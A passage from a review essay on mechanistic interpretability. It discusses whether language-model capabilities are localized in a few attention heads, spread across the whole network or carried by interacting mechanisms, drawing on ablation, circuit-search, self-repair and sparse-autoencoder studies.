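| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Choice of "he" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
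| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Sums in digits and sums in words clearly share a circuit, so the wording matters little. The arithmetic circuits are almost useless for the language tasks. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely dissociated, and they found the same broad pattern with larger circuits. Even the circuits for working out the structure of a sentence did poorly at working out the structure of a sum, and vice versa.

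The separation is less clear in the other direction. The language circuits score 0.23 to 0.29 on sums in digits, which is 38% to 48% of the arithmetic circuit's score of 0.60. The separation is clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where the language circuits score at most 0.09 and the arithmetic circuit scores 0.41. The circuit for spelling out a sum also does surprisingly well at arithmetic, but Kisako and colleagues suspect that the fixed circuit size of 2.5% gave it connections it did not need.

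This experiment tests whether a circuit is sufficient for another task. It does not ablate the arithmetic circuit to see whether the model can still perform language tasks, so it isn't a double dissociation in the neuropsychological sense. Kisako and colleagues also caution that circuits that share few connections may still depend on one another, because a few shared connections can matter a great deal. Other methods might find different circuits for the same tasks.

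The results also don't suggest that language has a single location. In the table, the circuit for naming a category is nearly useless for verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues compared five tasks about the form of language with five that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city. The median overlap between two circuits, measured as the share of their combined connections that appear in both, was 0.15 when both tasks were about form and 0.11 when only one was. Form circuits did somewhat better on each other's tasks than on the rest, but every circuit included all of the model's MLPs.

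### Capabilities tied to named parts

The capabilities with the clearest links to particular parts are narrow ones:

| Capability | Parts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 26 heads in GPT-2 small | The circuit alone reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference |
| Arithmetic | L15H13 and L16H21 in Llama-3.1-8B | Ablation costs about 35 points on GSM8K |
| Swearing | L11H2 in Llama-3.1-8B | Ablation removes 82% of swear words |
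| Rhyming | L0H29 in Llama-3.1-8B | Ablation lowers accuracy from 65.5% to 46.9% |
| Writing short programs | L17H13 and four other heads in Qwen-2.5-7B | Ablation lowers accuracy from 37.6% to 2.7% |
| Answering some multiple-choice tests | L0H22 in Llama-3.2-1B | Ablation lowers accuracy on MMLU from 45.9% to 24.6% |

Researchers have a fair idea of what the heads do only for indirect object identification and arithmetic. For the others, they know that ablating the heads lowers a score, but not why.

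Neither hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B nor grammar as a whole is on the list. Programming is a borderline case, since the Llama models kept about four-fifths of their accuracy after losing their code heads. Bair and colleagues used common sense and reading comprehension mainly as controls and did not search for heads specific to either. All of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and tasks that need only a short answer, story or program. None tested whether the ability to carry out a long project, which requires a model to plan, use tools and correct its own mistakes, can be localized.

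## The view that a capability belongs to the whole network

Researchers looking for the parts behind a capability usually stop at the first set that passes their tests. Wang and colleagues described one circuit for naming the indirect object, and Bair and colleagues reported one set of five heads for each capability. If many other sets would pass the same tests, there is no more reason to locate the capability in the set a researcher found than in any of the others. Some researchers go further and conclude that capabilities belong to the whole network.

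The claim that a capability belongs to the whole network could mean that the capability is spread thinly, as Lashley believed of memory, which would make it close to aggregative. It could also mean that the capability depends on the way nearly all the parts are connected, and then it would be far from aggregative. The capability would not have a location in either case.

### Two circuits for one task

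In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue against what they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, the assumption that each function of a language model has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. Few researchers state this outright, but Chen and colleagues see it in papers that describe "the" circuit for a task and in the benchmarks used to score circuit searches. Some benchmarks score a search by whether it finds a known circuit planted in a small transformer, while others reward the smallest circuit that still does the task.

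Their experiments select connections between components. In a transformer, each component can read the output of every earlier one, which gives GPT-2 small about 32,500 connections when each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. A circuit is the set of connections that are kept, and the rest contribute zero. This test is stricter than that of Wang and colleagues, who replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that such replacements still carry information about the prompt. They report that well-known circuits fall to near-random performance without that information.

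Chen and colleagues extend the search method of Yu and colleagues, which learns a probability of keeping each connection. Training reduces a weighted sum of four quantities:

- the circuit's error on the task
- the share of the network's connections that it keeps
- how far the rest of the network is from guessing once the circuit is gone
- the overlap with circuits found earlier

The fourth quantity is their addition:

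overlap penalty = (sum of the keeping probabilities of connections in earlier circuits) / (number of connections in the network)

On the indirect object task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the network. Both always preferred the right name to the wrong one. They shared 96 connections, 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starts overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other tests, such as choosing between "herself" and "himself" or completing the documentation of a Python function, the paired circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and were right at least 91% of the time.

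Older search methods are also unstable. One of them, ACDC, removes connections one at a time if they have little effect. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer, the resulting circuits shared 174 of 608 connections. Another method gave different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

The two circuits differ much less in their components than in their connections. Each uses about 70% of the components, and they share 64% of the components that either one uses. Two circuits could use the same heads but connect them differently, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that five heads matter greatly for mathematics.

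### A small common core

Chen and colleagues then ran the search twenty times. The table shows how many connections all the circuits found so far had in common, and how many appeared in at least one of them.

| Circuits found | In all of them | In at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 918 | 918 |
| 2 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 16 | 11 | 6,732 |
| 20 | 11 | 7,382 |

They read the shrinking intersection as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core. But the last four searches removed nothing from it, and chance cannot explain the eleven connections that remain. Three random circuits would be expected to share fewer than one connection, but the first three circuits shared 105. The eleven remaining connections also reach over 90% accuracy by themselves. These figures seem to fit a small core with many interchangeable additions at least as well as a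 capability with no specific location.

Chen and colleagues anticipate this reply. Within the eleven, they found a chain of three connections that is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of one attention head in a late layer, then to the output. When they removed any one of the three connections from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or more, so none of them is indispensable.

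However, removing any two of them cut accuracy to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. Scoring answers only as right or wrong may exaggerate the contrast, because each removal alone could remove more than half of the model's margin in favour of the right name without changing its answer. The result is still puzzling, because removing one connection already breaks the chain.

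The three core connections together look close to essential. Without them, the circuits found earlier averaged 52.3%, and a search that could not use any of them found no circuit above 80%. Chen and colleagues answer that the core is needed only because the task mixes two sentence patterns. The recipient is the first of the two names in half the prompts, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the second in the other half. When they searched separately for each pattern, they found sparse, working circuits that avoid the core.

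This answer is weaker than it looks, because a circuit that has to handle only the first pattern can pass the test by always giving the first name, without detecting that "John" occurs twice. Such a circuit would lack the capability that the test is supposed to measure.

### What happens when one circuit is gone

When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, the model's accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Removing the second circuit instead reduced accuracy to 45.8%. If the two circuits were independent mechanisms, the model should still have been able to do the task with either one removed.

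They present these low figures as a sign of quality, because the figures show that the circuit includes what the task needs. The search also selected for low figures, since its third quantity rewards circuits whose removal leaves the model guessing. But neither point explains why the other circuit fails to perform the task.

One possibility is that the 96 shared connections are crucial, and the experiments on the core support this. If the first circuit contains even two of the three core connections, removing those two would be enough to ruin the full model's performance. The other possibility is that the second circuit works on its own, but removing the first leaves some 30,000 other connections on, and their contributions may interfere with it. To separate the two explanations, one could remove only the shared connections, and then only the 1,062 that are unique to the first circuit.

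Either explanation counts against the claim that such circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". Chen and colleagues use this claim to distinguish their circuits from backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. They have shown that each circuit can do the task alone, but it may not be doing so in the intact model.

### Whether the search builds its own solution

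A search that can switch 32,500 connections on or off might assemble a solution that the model never uses. The three-connection chain looks like an example. Wang and colleagues had classified its attention head, head 7 of layer 10, as a negative name mover, which makes the correct name less likely in the intact model. In the chain, this head receives no input that could direct its attention, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly. If it suppresses every name it attends to, it will suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary", the correct answer, ahead.

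Chen and colleagues can reply that ACDC, which does not train a mask, also gives unstable results. But the searches could disagree because they choose arbitrarily among connections that hardly matter.

Another limitation is that the experiments used only small models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 small because it was the only model that all the earlier methods supported. They repeated the twenty searches on one other model, Pythia-160M, which is about the same size. For the indirect object task, 39 connections were common to all twenty circuits and 11,470 appeared in at least one. But these circuits averaged only 79.6% accuracy, so they are poorer explanations than those for GPT-2.

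In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion, although the two papers share an author. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used five sets of words, four grouped by frequency from rare to common and one mixed. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

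Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits for copying rare and common words carry out the same computation, although the circuits differ in slight but systematic ways. To test whether the differences reflected separate mechanisms, they took the connections that appeared in the circuits for only one frequency band and added them to the connections common to all bands. These additions improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

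Their tests can detect a real difference between circuits. When they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The tests then showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

So the number of circuits is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. Twenty circuits that share few connections might be twenty ways of drawing a boundary around one computation. The three-connection chain may be an exception, if it works as suggested above, but it would then be the circuit least likely to describe the intact model.

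### Why many circuits might be expected

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, which they base on superposition. The term usually means that a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. Their argument needs only the related fact that all components write to the same stream, where their contributions add up. It has four steps:

1. Near the model's normal state, each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the scores on each prompt. A circuit's effect is the sum of these amounts.
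2. Different sets can have the same sum. If four connections add 5, 4, 3 and 2 to the score of the right name, the first and last together add 7, and so do the middle two, although the pairs share nothing.
3. Divide the possible scores into a grid of small cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, and if the cells are crowded enough, some of these will have little overlap.
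4. If the model prefers its answers by a wide enough margin, small differences in the scores do not change them, so the two circuits are equally accurate.

The third step guarantees a match only if there are more circuits than cells, which fails with enough prompts. A match must hold on every prompt, so each added prompt multiplies the number of cells. The proof treats each head or MLP as a single connection, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 connections and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With 156 prompts, even two cells per prompt make 2¹⁵⁶ cells, so a match is no longer guaranteed. The experiments distinguish many more connections, so matches are much more likely there than in the proof.

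A match also shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and both could be useless. The proof can conclude that they work only by separately assuming that they stay close to the full model. The argument therefore makes it plausible that a working circuit has alternatives, but it doesn't show that any given task has two working circuits.

The first step in the argument that a capability belongs to the whole network assumes that the connections do not interact, so their effects can be added together. Treating the capability as a sum in this way is almost the opposite of emergence in Wimsatt's sense. If the assumption holds, the capability has no unique location because many different combinations of effects add up to the same total.

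### Counting every explanation of a small network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

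Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a series of logic gates that fit its neurons' activity. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the steps. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons.

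When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Chen and colleagues regard this work as the closest to their own, but note that it used simple networks and tasks.

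Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation. They suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that works.

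### The argument from complex systems

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes a more general argument that does not depend on counting circuits. In his example, a network learns to recognise cats, and the ability is spread across its weights rather than located in any single neuron or layer. Havlík holds that nobody can work out a network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons, or the reverse. He compares this to what the philosopher Mark Bedau calls weak emergence, in which the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it or simulate it. He thinks that even a more detailed account of the mechanism would not let anyone deduce the ability.

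The premise that no neuron recognises cats is true but proves little, because no part of Wimsatt's oscillator oscillates either, and engineers can explain the oscillator completely. Havlík also relies on the sensitivity of neural networks, citing a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the result of training as much as new random weights would. This sensitivity makes the result of training hard to predict, but it does not show that the finished network is equally hard to analyse. Some finished networks tolerate much larger changes, such as swapping two layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

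In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. Silberstein and Chemero had made a related case about the brain. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp could describe those weights faithfully. If it could, they suggest, the model could probably be much smaller. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

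This argument is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one capability, which may involve much less of the model. The point about unusual cases applies to both, as the worst-case failures of Wang and colleagues' circuit suggest.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past findings that did not generalize. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to something else. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding components for one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Such cases show that researchers often overstate what a single part does, but they do not rule out Burnston's contextualist kind of decomposition.

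Hendrycks and Hiscott's most direct evidence is that models often behave much as before after losing entire layers. They infer that the organization of the components matters more than the components individually. But if organization were decisive, removing a layer should do great harm. A capability that declines only slightly when any layer is removed comes closer to meeting Wimsatt's size condition. The evidence is also mixed. Shrestha and colleagues found that models that lost a layer could mostly still summarize but often failed at school mathematics.

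As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. They report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. This approach still identifies and changes something inside the model, so its success would be better evidence for choosing different parts than for giving up on parts altogether.

The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a similar position, that faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems until they are useless to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They propose that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and argue that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined.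 If they are right, a claim about a circuit can be true or false even in a very complex network. But a faithful explanation could still be long, and researchers could not use faithfulness to choose among explanations that fit equally well, such as those Méloux and colleagues found.

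## The view that a capability is an organized mechanism

Several philosophers hold that the parts of a neural network have roles that researchers can discover, but that a capability comes from how the parts work together. In their view, the effects of the separate parts therefore need not add up to the capability. Similarly, an explanation of a clock that names only its most important gear, or that credits the timekeeping to the clock as a whole, leaves out how the gears mesh.

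### Networks studied like organisms

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza applies mechanistic explanation, which is common in neuroscience, to neural networks. A part of a mechanism can itself be a mechanism with smaller parts, and researchers stop dividing at whatever level suits their purpose. Rabiza thinks a single neuron is often too small for its contribution to the network's behavior to be clear.

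Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. Most methods in explainable AI provide only narrow information, such as which part of a picture most influenced a decision. This information was not enough to explain why CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could mistake an apple for a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Researchers could explain the mistake, and predict similar ones, after they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

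Besides decomposition and localization, Kästner and Crook recommend *recomposition*, which means rebuilding the system from what one has learned about its parts. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The researchers generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron in the early layers and grouped the neurons by what they responded to, such as curves. They followed the connections backwards and found that simple edge filters fed into line detectors, which fed into curve detectors. They varied the fill and colour of artificial curves to check that the curve detectors were not just detecting certain curved objects. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to match their description, and it responded to the same images much as the original did.

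Recomposition is a demanding test because the right parts in the wrong arrangement would fail it. It also shows that a few sentences can describe the function of about 50,000 parameters. But detecting curves is only an early step in recognizing objects, and it is much simpler than writing a program or solving a mathematics problem.

Kästner and Crook reply to the objection that large models are too complex for this approach. They argue that researchers don't have to examine every parameter, because the same patterns recur many times and an abstract description is often enough. Unlike neuroscientists, researchers studying a model also know every weight and can run any experiment they like. The work takes a lot of resources, but Kästner and Crook expect some findings to carry over from one model to another. That may be optimistic, given the components in Chinchilla that did worse when the format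 of the task changed slightly.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms, and none of these levels is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. They also reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, arguing that higher-level mechanisms are no less real than the smaller ones inside them.

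On this account, a capability could have several good circuits. Still, if two decompositions predict different results from removing a part, an experiment can show that at least one is wrong. Philosophical arguments can justify the search for mechanisms, but only such experiments can show how strongly the parts of a given model interact.

### Corrupting a head and restoring it

Activation patching works in two directions. A researcher can run the model on a normal prompt and corrupt one head by giving it its output from a contrasting prompt. Or she can run the model on the contrasting prompt and restore the head's normal output. If the head's effect did not depend on the rest of the model, corrupting it would cost exactly as much as restoring it gains. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the difference is the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it:

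loss from corrupting the head = gain from restoring it + interaction

Most studies measure the loss from corrupting a head, so they credit the head with an effect that partly depends on the state of the other components. The name mover L9H9 in GPT-2 small is an extreme case. Restoring it in an otherwise corrupted model raises the logit difference on the indirect object task by 2.58, the largest gain from any head. Corrupting it lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop. The interaction is −2.28, because the head adds much less when the rest of the model is also working normally.

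The heads that help detect a repeated name show the opposite pattern. Corrupting them does considerable harm, but restoring them does almost nothing, because the contrasting prompt has three different names and the later heads have no repetition to act on. So neither the losses from corrupting heads nor the gains from restoring them reliably identify the important ones. A ranking by losses puts several backup name movers far too low, while a ranking by gains leaves eight of the nine heads that help detect the repetition out of the top 26.

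Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings on several tasks. A correlation of 1 means that they agree completely.

| Task | Contrasting prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
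| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a year that must be later than another | A substantially different prompt | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Completing a year that must be later than another | A substantially different prompt | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The second and third rows use the same model and task, so the contrasting prompt alone can determine whether the heads seem to interact. The drawback of the closer prompt, which swaps the two names, is that one name still occurs twice, so the heads that detect repetition hardly change. All four induction heads, which help with this detection, then drop out of the top 26.

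### Removing 26 heads or all 144

Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 of the model's heads lowers it by only 3.68. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating just the 26 heads had the larger effect on 860 of 1,000 pairs of prompts, so a few unusual sentences cannot explain the result.

The other 118 heads explain this. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is working, so on average they help, but raises it by about 1.08 when the circuit is gone, so without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues removed their first circuit, the second may have failed because the remaining connections interfered with it.

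On average, these 118 heads have opposite effects in the two situations. A logarithm or any other transformation that keeps the scores in order can change the size of an effect but not whether it is a gain or a loss, so no such change of scale could remove the interaction and give the heads a fixed contribution.

### Self-repair

Replacing all the heads at once reveals little about which ones work together. Gong and colleagues ablated smaller groups by setting their outputs to zero. The intact model favoured the right name by a logit difference of 2.57 on their prompts, and the table shows how much each ablation reduced this difference.

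| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate losses | Joint loss | Joint loss divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| The eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Testing only the first group would suggest that the name movers matter little and that their effects nearly add up, and so would testing only the second. The large interaction is between the groups, each of which can perform much of the other's function. Random sets of the same size were roughly additive. Even with all eleven heads removed, the model kept about half its preference for the right name, so these heads and their backups are not the whole mechanism.

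Gong and colleagues also measured each group's direct contribution to the output. The name movers contributed 2.52 to the logit difference. After they were removed, the contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. The documented backups therefore supplied only about half of the compensation. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

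Rescaling explains only a small part of self-repair. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so removing some heads can automatically amplify the others. But when Gong and colleagues kept the scaling fixed at its original values, the backups still showed about 80% of the growth in importance.

Ordinary ablation can miss a backup component, because removing the backup changes nothing while the main component works. Gong and colleagues prove that other measurements of single components in the intact model can also fail to distinguish a backup from a component that has nothing to do with the task.

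They therefore ranked heads by how much more their ablation mattered once the name movers were gone. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% in a ranking by ordinary single ablations. When they instead started by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers and not to damage in general. But in a broader test, the researchers removed four kinds of heads in turn, including the name movers, and the method's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a direct test of which heads carry out the repair.

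Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the eight backups differ. Three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. When the name movers weren't working, L10H2 became about six times as important, and L11H2 went from harming the task to helping it. These experiments used outputs from contrasting prompts instead of zeros, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those of Gong and colleagues. But they suggest that "backup" covers heads that relate to the name movers in several different ways.

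### Parts that cooperate and parts that duplicate each other

If a capability is a mechanism, parts that do the same job should be able to replace each other, and parts that perform successive steps should depend on each other. Aghilar and colleagues measured these interactions among ten heads from the indirect object circuit by testing all 1,024 combinations of working and ablated heads. For each pair, they recorded the strongest synergy (the two heads achieving more together than separately) and the strongest redundancy across all combinations of the other eight.

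| Roles of the two heads | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Most of this fits Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads can both detect that "John" has already occurred, so one can replace the other. S-inhibition heads use that information and depend on the heads that supply it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same dependence by a different method. They tested 36 pairs, each made up of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repetition, and in every pair each head had less effect once the other was removed.

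Pairs of heads with the same role fit less well. Aghilar and colleagues describe them at one point as mostly redundant, but on average, both name movers and S-inhibition heads show more synergy than redundancy. These figures are also based on the strongest interaction in any of 256 situations, so a typical interaction would be weaker.

A single head's contribution can vary widely depending on which other heads are working. The name mover L10H0 makes the result worse by 0.24 when none of the other nine heads is working, but improves it by 0.78 in the most favourable combination. Someone who tested L10H0 only by itself would think the model would do better without it.

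The largest count of interactions comes from *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which studied Geneformer, a transformer that takes the activity of genes in a cell as input, much as a language model takes words. The parts were learned features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that an auxiliary network extracts. Kendiukhov ablated eight sets of three features and measured the effects on features in a later layer. Of 5,000 joint effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects, 5.8% matched it and 0.14% exceeded it. Within a set, the joint effect was typically 55% to 67% of the sum.

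Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and has no steps that require several features at once. The data do not support this reading well. If a step requires both A and B, ablating either one destroys it and ablating both does no further damage, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If A and B are backups for each other, the joint effect is larger than the sum, as it was for the name movers. The results are therefore evidence against backups, but they are what we would expect to see if many steps did require several features, or if features carried overlapping information.

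Seven of the eight sets each came from a single biological pathway, so Kendiukhov was testing features that were likely to be related. Random sets might have looked more additive, as they did in GPT-2 small. The study still shows that interactions also occur outside attention heads and the indirect object task.

### When interactions disappear

An interaction disappears if later layers respond linearly or if nothing downstream combines the two changes. Its size is roughly proportional to the product of the sizes of the changes, so halving both changes roughly halves their separate effects but reduces the interaction to about a quarter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested part of this by gradually moving a head's output from its normal value to its contrasting one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion, as expected when only one of the two changes grows.

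This explains why an early study of gender bias, which exchanged "she" for "he", found almost no interaction and then assumed there was none. It also casts doubt on some benchmarks for circuit searches, which use small transformers that a compiler builds from a written program, with a separate part of the stream for each variable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A search method could do well on these benchmarks without having to handle the interactions in a trained language model.

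Studies that localize a capability can also look additive because they ablate heads at random. Bair and colleagues ablated random sets of about 20 heads out of 1,024, and most heads in such a set have little to do with the task or with one another. Random sets in GPT-2 small were also roughly additive, even though eleven heads in that model have a joint effect nearly twice the sum of their individual effects. An additive equation may therefore fit random ablations well and still fail for the heads that matter most. This does not undermine the finding that five heads matter greatly for mathematics, but what other heads would do if those five stayed off permanently remains an open question.

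### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on three questions, although few researchers hold any of them in so pure a form.

| | A few components | The whole network | An organized mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large are the interactions? | Small enough to ignore among the most important parts | Small if the capability is spread thinly, and large nearly everywhere if it depends on all the connections | Large among parts with related roles, and small among most others |
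| Do better parts exist? | Perhaps, but heads and neurons are often good enough | No, because any division would miss how the whole behaves | Yes, but even good parts will interact |
| Does removal last? | Yes, once the right parts are gone | No, unless the whole model suffers | Only if the backups are gone as well |

The evidence on the size of interactions favours the third view for the indirect object task, where strong interactions follow the roles of the heads. But nearly all of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, the best evidence is that a search that allowed for interactions found a more damaging set of five heads than one that ignored them. The difference was noticeable but not overwhelming, and neither search could reveal how many backups the model has.

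Two heads might interact because researchers have divided the model into the wrong parts. If the heads jointly store one piece of information, they will interact strongly when researchers count them separately, and the interaction will disappear when researchers count them as one part. The curve detectors give some hope of finding better parts, since the useful unit was a group of neurons that no engineer had specified, but Geneformer's learned features still interacted.

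The disagreement about removal has the most direct consequences for safety. Gong and colleagues warn that researchers may believe they have removed a behaviour when the model still produces it through other components. The backups in GPT-2 small took over immediately, without retraining. A developer who releases a model's weights also cannot stop others from training it further.

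## Whether a better choice of parts would make capabilities add up

The name movers and their backups interact strongly when researchers treat each attention head as one part, but heads may be the wrong parts. The choice of parts can change a test's result. In Wimsatt's genetic example, genes failed the rearrangement test but chromosomes passed it. Someone who expects capabilities to be additive can therefore reply that they would add up if researchers found better parts.

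This reply is trivially true unless it limits what counts as a part. If we keep merging parts that interact, we end up with one part, the whole model, which has nothing left to interact with. We could also define a separate part for every prompt, responsible only for the answer to that prompt, and the model's total score would be an exact sum. Neither division would help a developer remove a capability or predict how the model will handle a new prompt. The reply is interesting only if the parts are much smaller than the model, people can understand them, and their effects still add up on prompts that weren't used to find them.

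### Features from a second network

The usual reason for looking beyond neurons is superposition, which would make each neuron take part in several unrelated features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that researchers train to separate them. It takes an activation x, the list of numbers at one point in the model, and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of candidate features:

activity of feature i: aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

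rebuilt activation: x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a constant

Here eᵢ is the direction in x that makes feature i active, bᵢ sets its threshold, and dᵢ is the vector it adds back. In the basic version, training minimizes this quantity:

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalizes activity so that only a few features are active at once. λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures what the model can do.

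The autoencoder's copy is never perfect, and what it leaves out can matter a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when its later layers receive a copy from one of the best autoencoders of the time instead of the original. The model usually did about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That was with one autoencoder at one layer, and studying a circuit of features requires several.

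Common ways of reporting the autoencoder's error make it look small. Suppose a model's prediction error, or loss, is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with an activation set to zero, and 2.4 with the autoencoder's copy in place of that activation. The copy recovers 95% of the difference. But a good model improves very slowly with more training, so the last 5% may represent most of the computing power used to train the model. As Bushnaq points out, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

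The dictionary also depends on the researcher's choices. A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one version to another. They do not think this is necessarily a problem, but it is a problem for the claim that capabilities add up over the right parts, unless capabilities add up at every level of detail or someone can say which level is right.

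### Attribution graphs

A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of a block, such as an MLP, and predicts the block's output. Researchers can therefore replace a model's blocks with transcoders, and the result is called a *replacement model*. To explain one answer, they run the replacement model on the prompt and draw an *attribution graph*, with an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects. The graph includes whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce as an error term.

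The arrows into a feature add up to its total input only because researchers usually hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. Removing a feature from the real model could change those patterns too. Ignoring such changes would be a serious omission for indirect object identification, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

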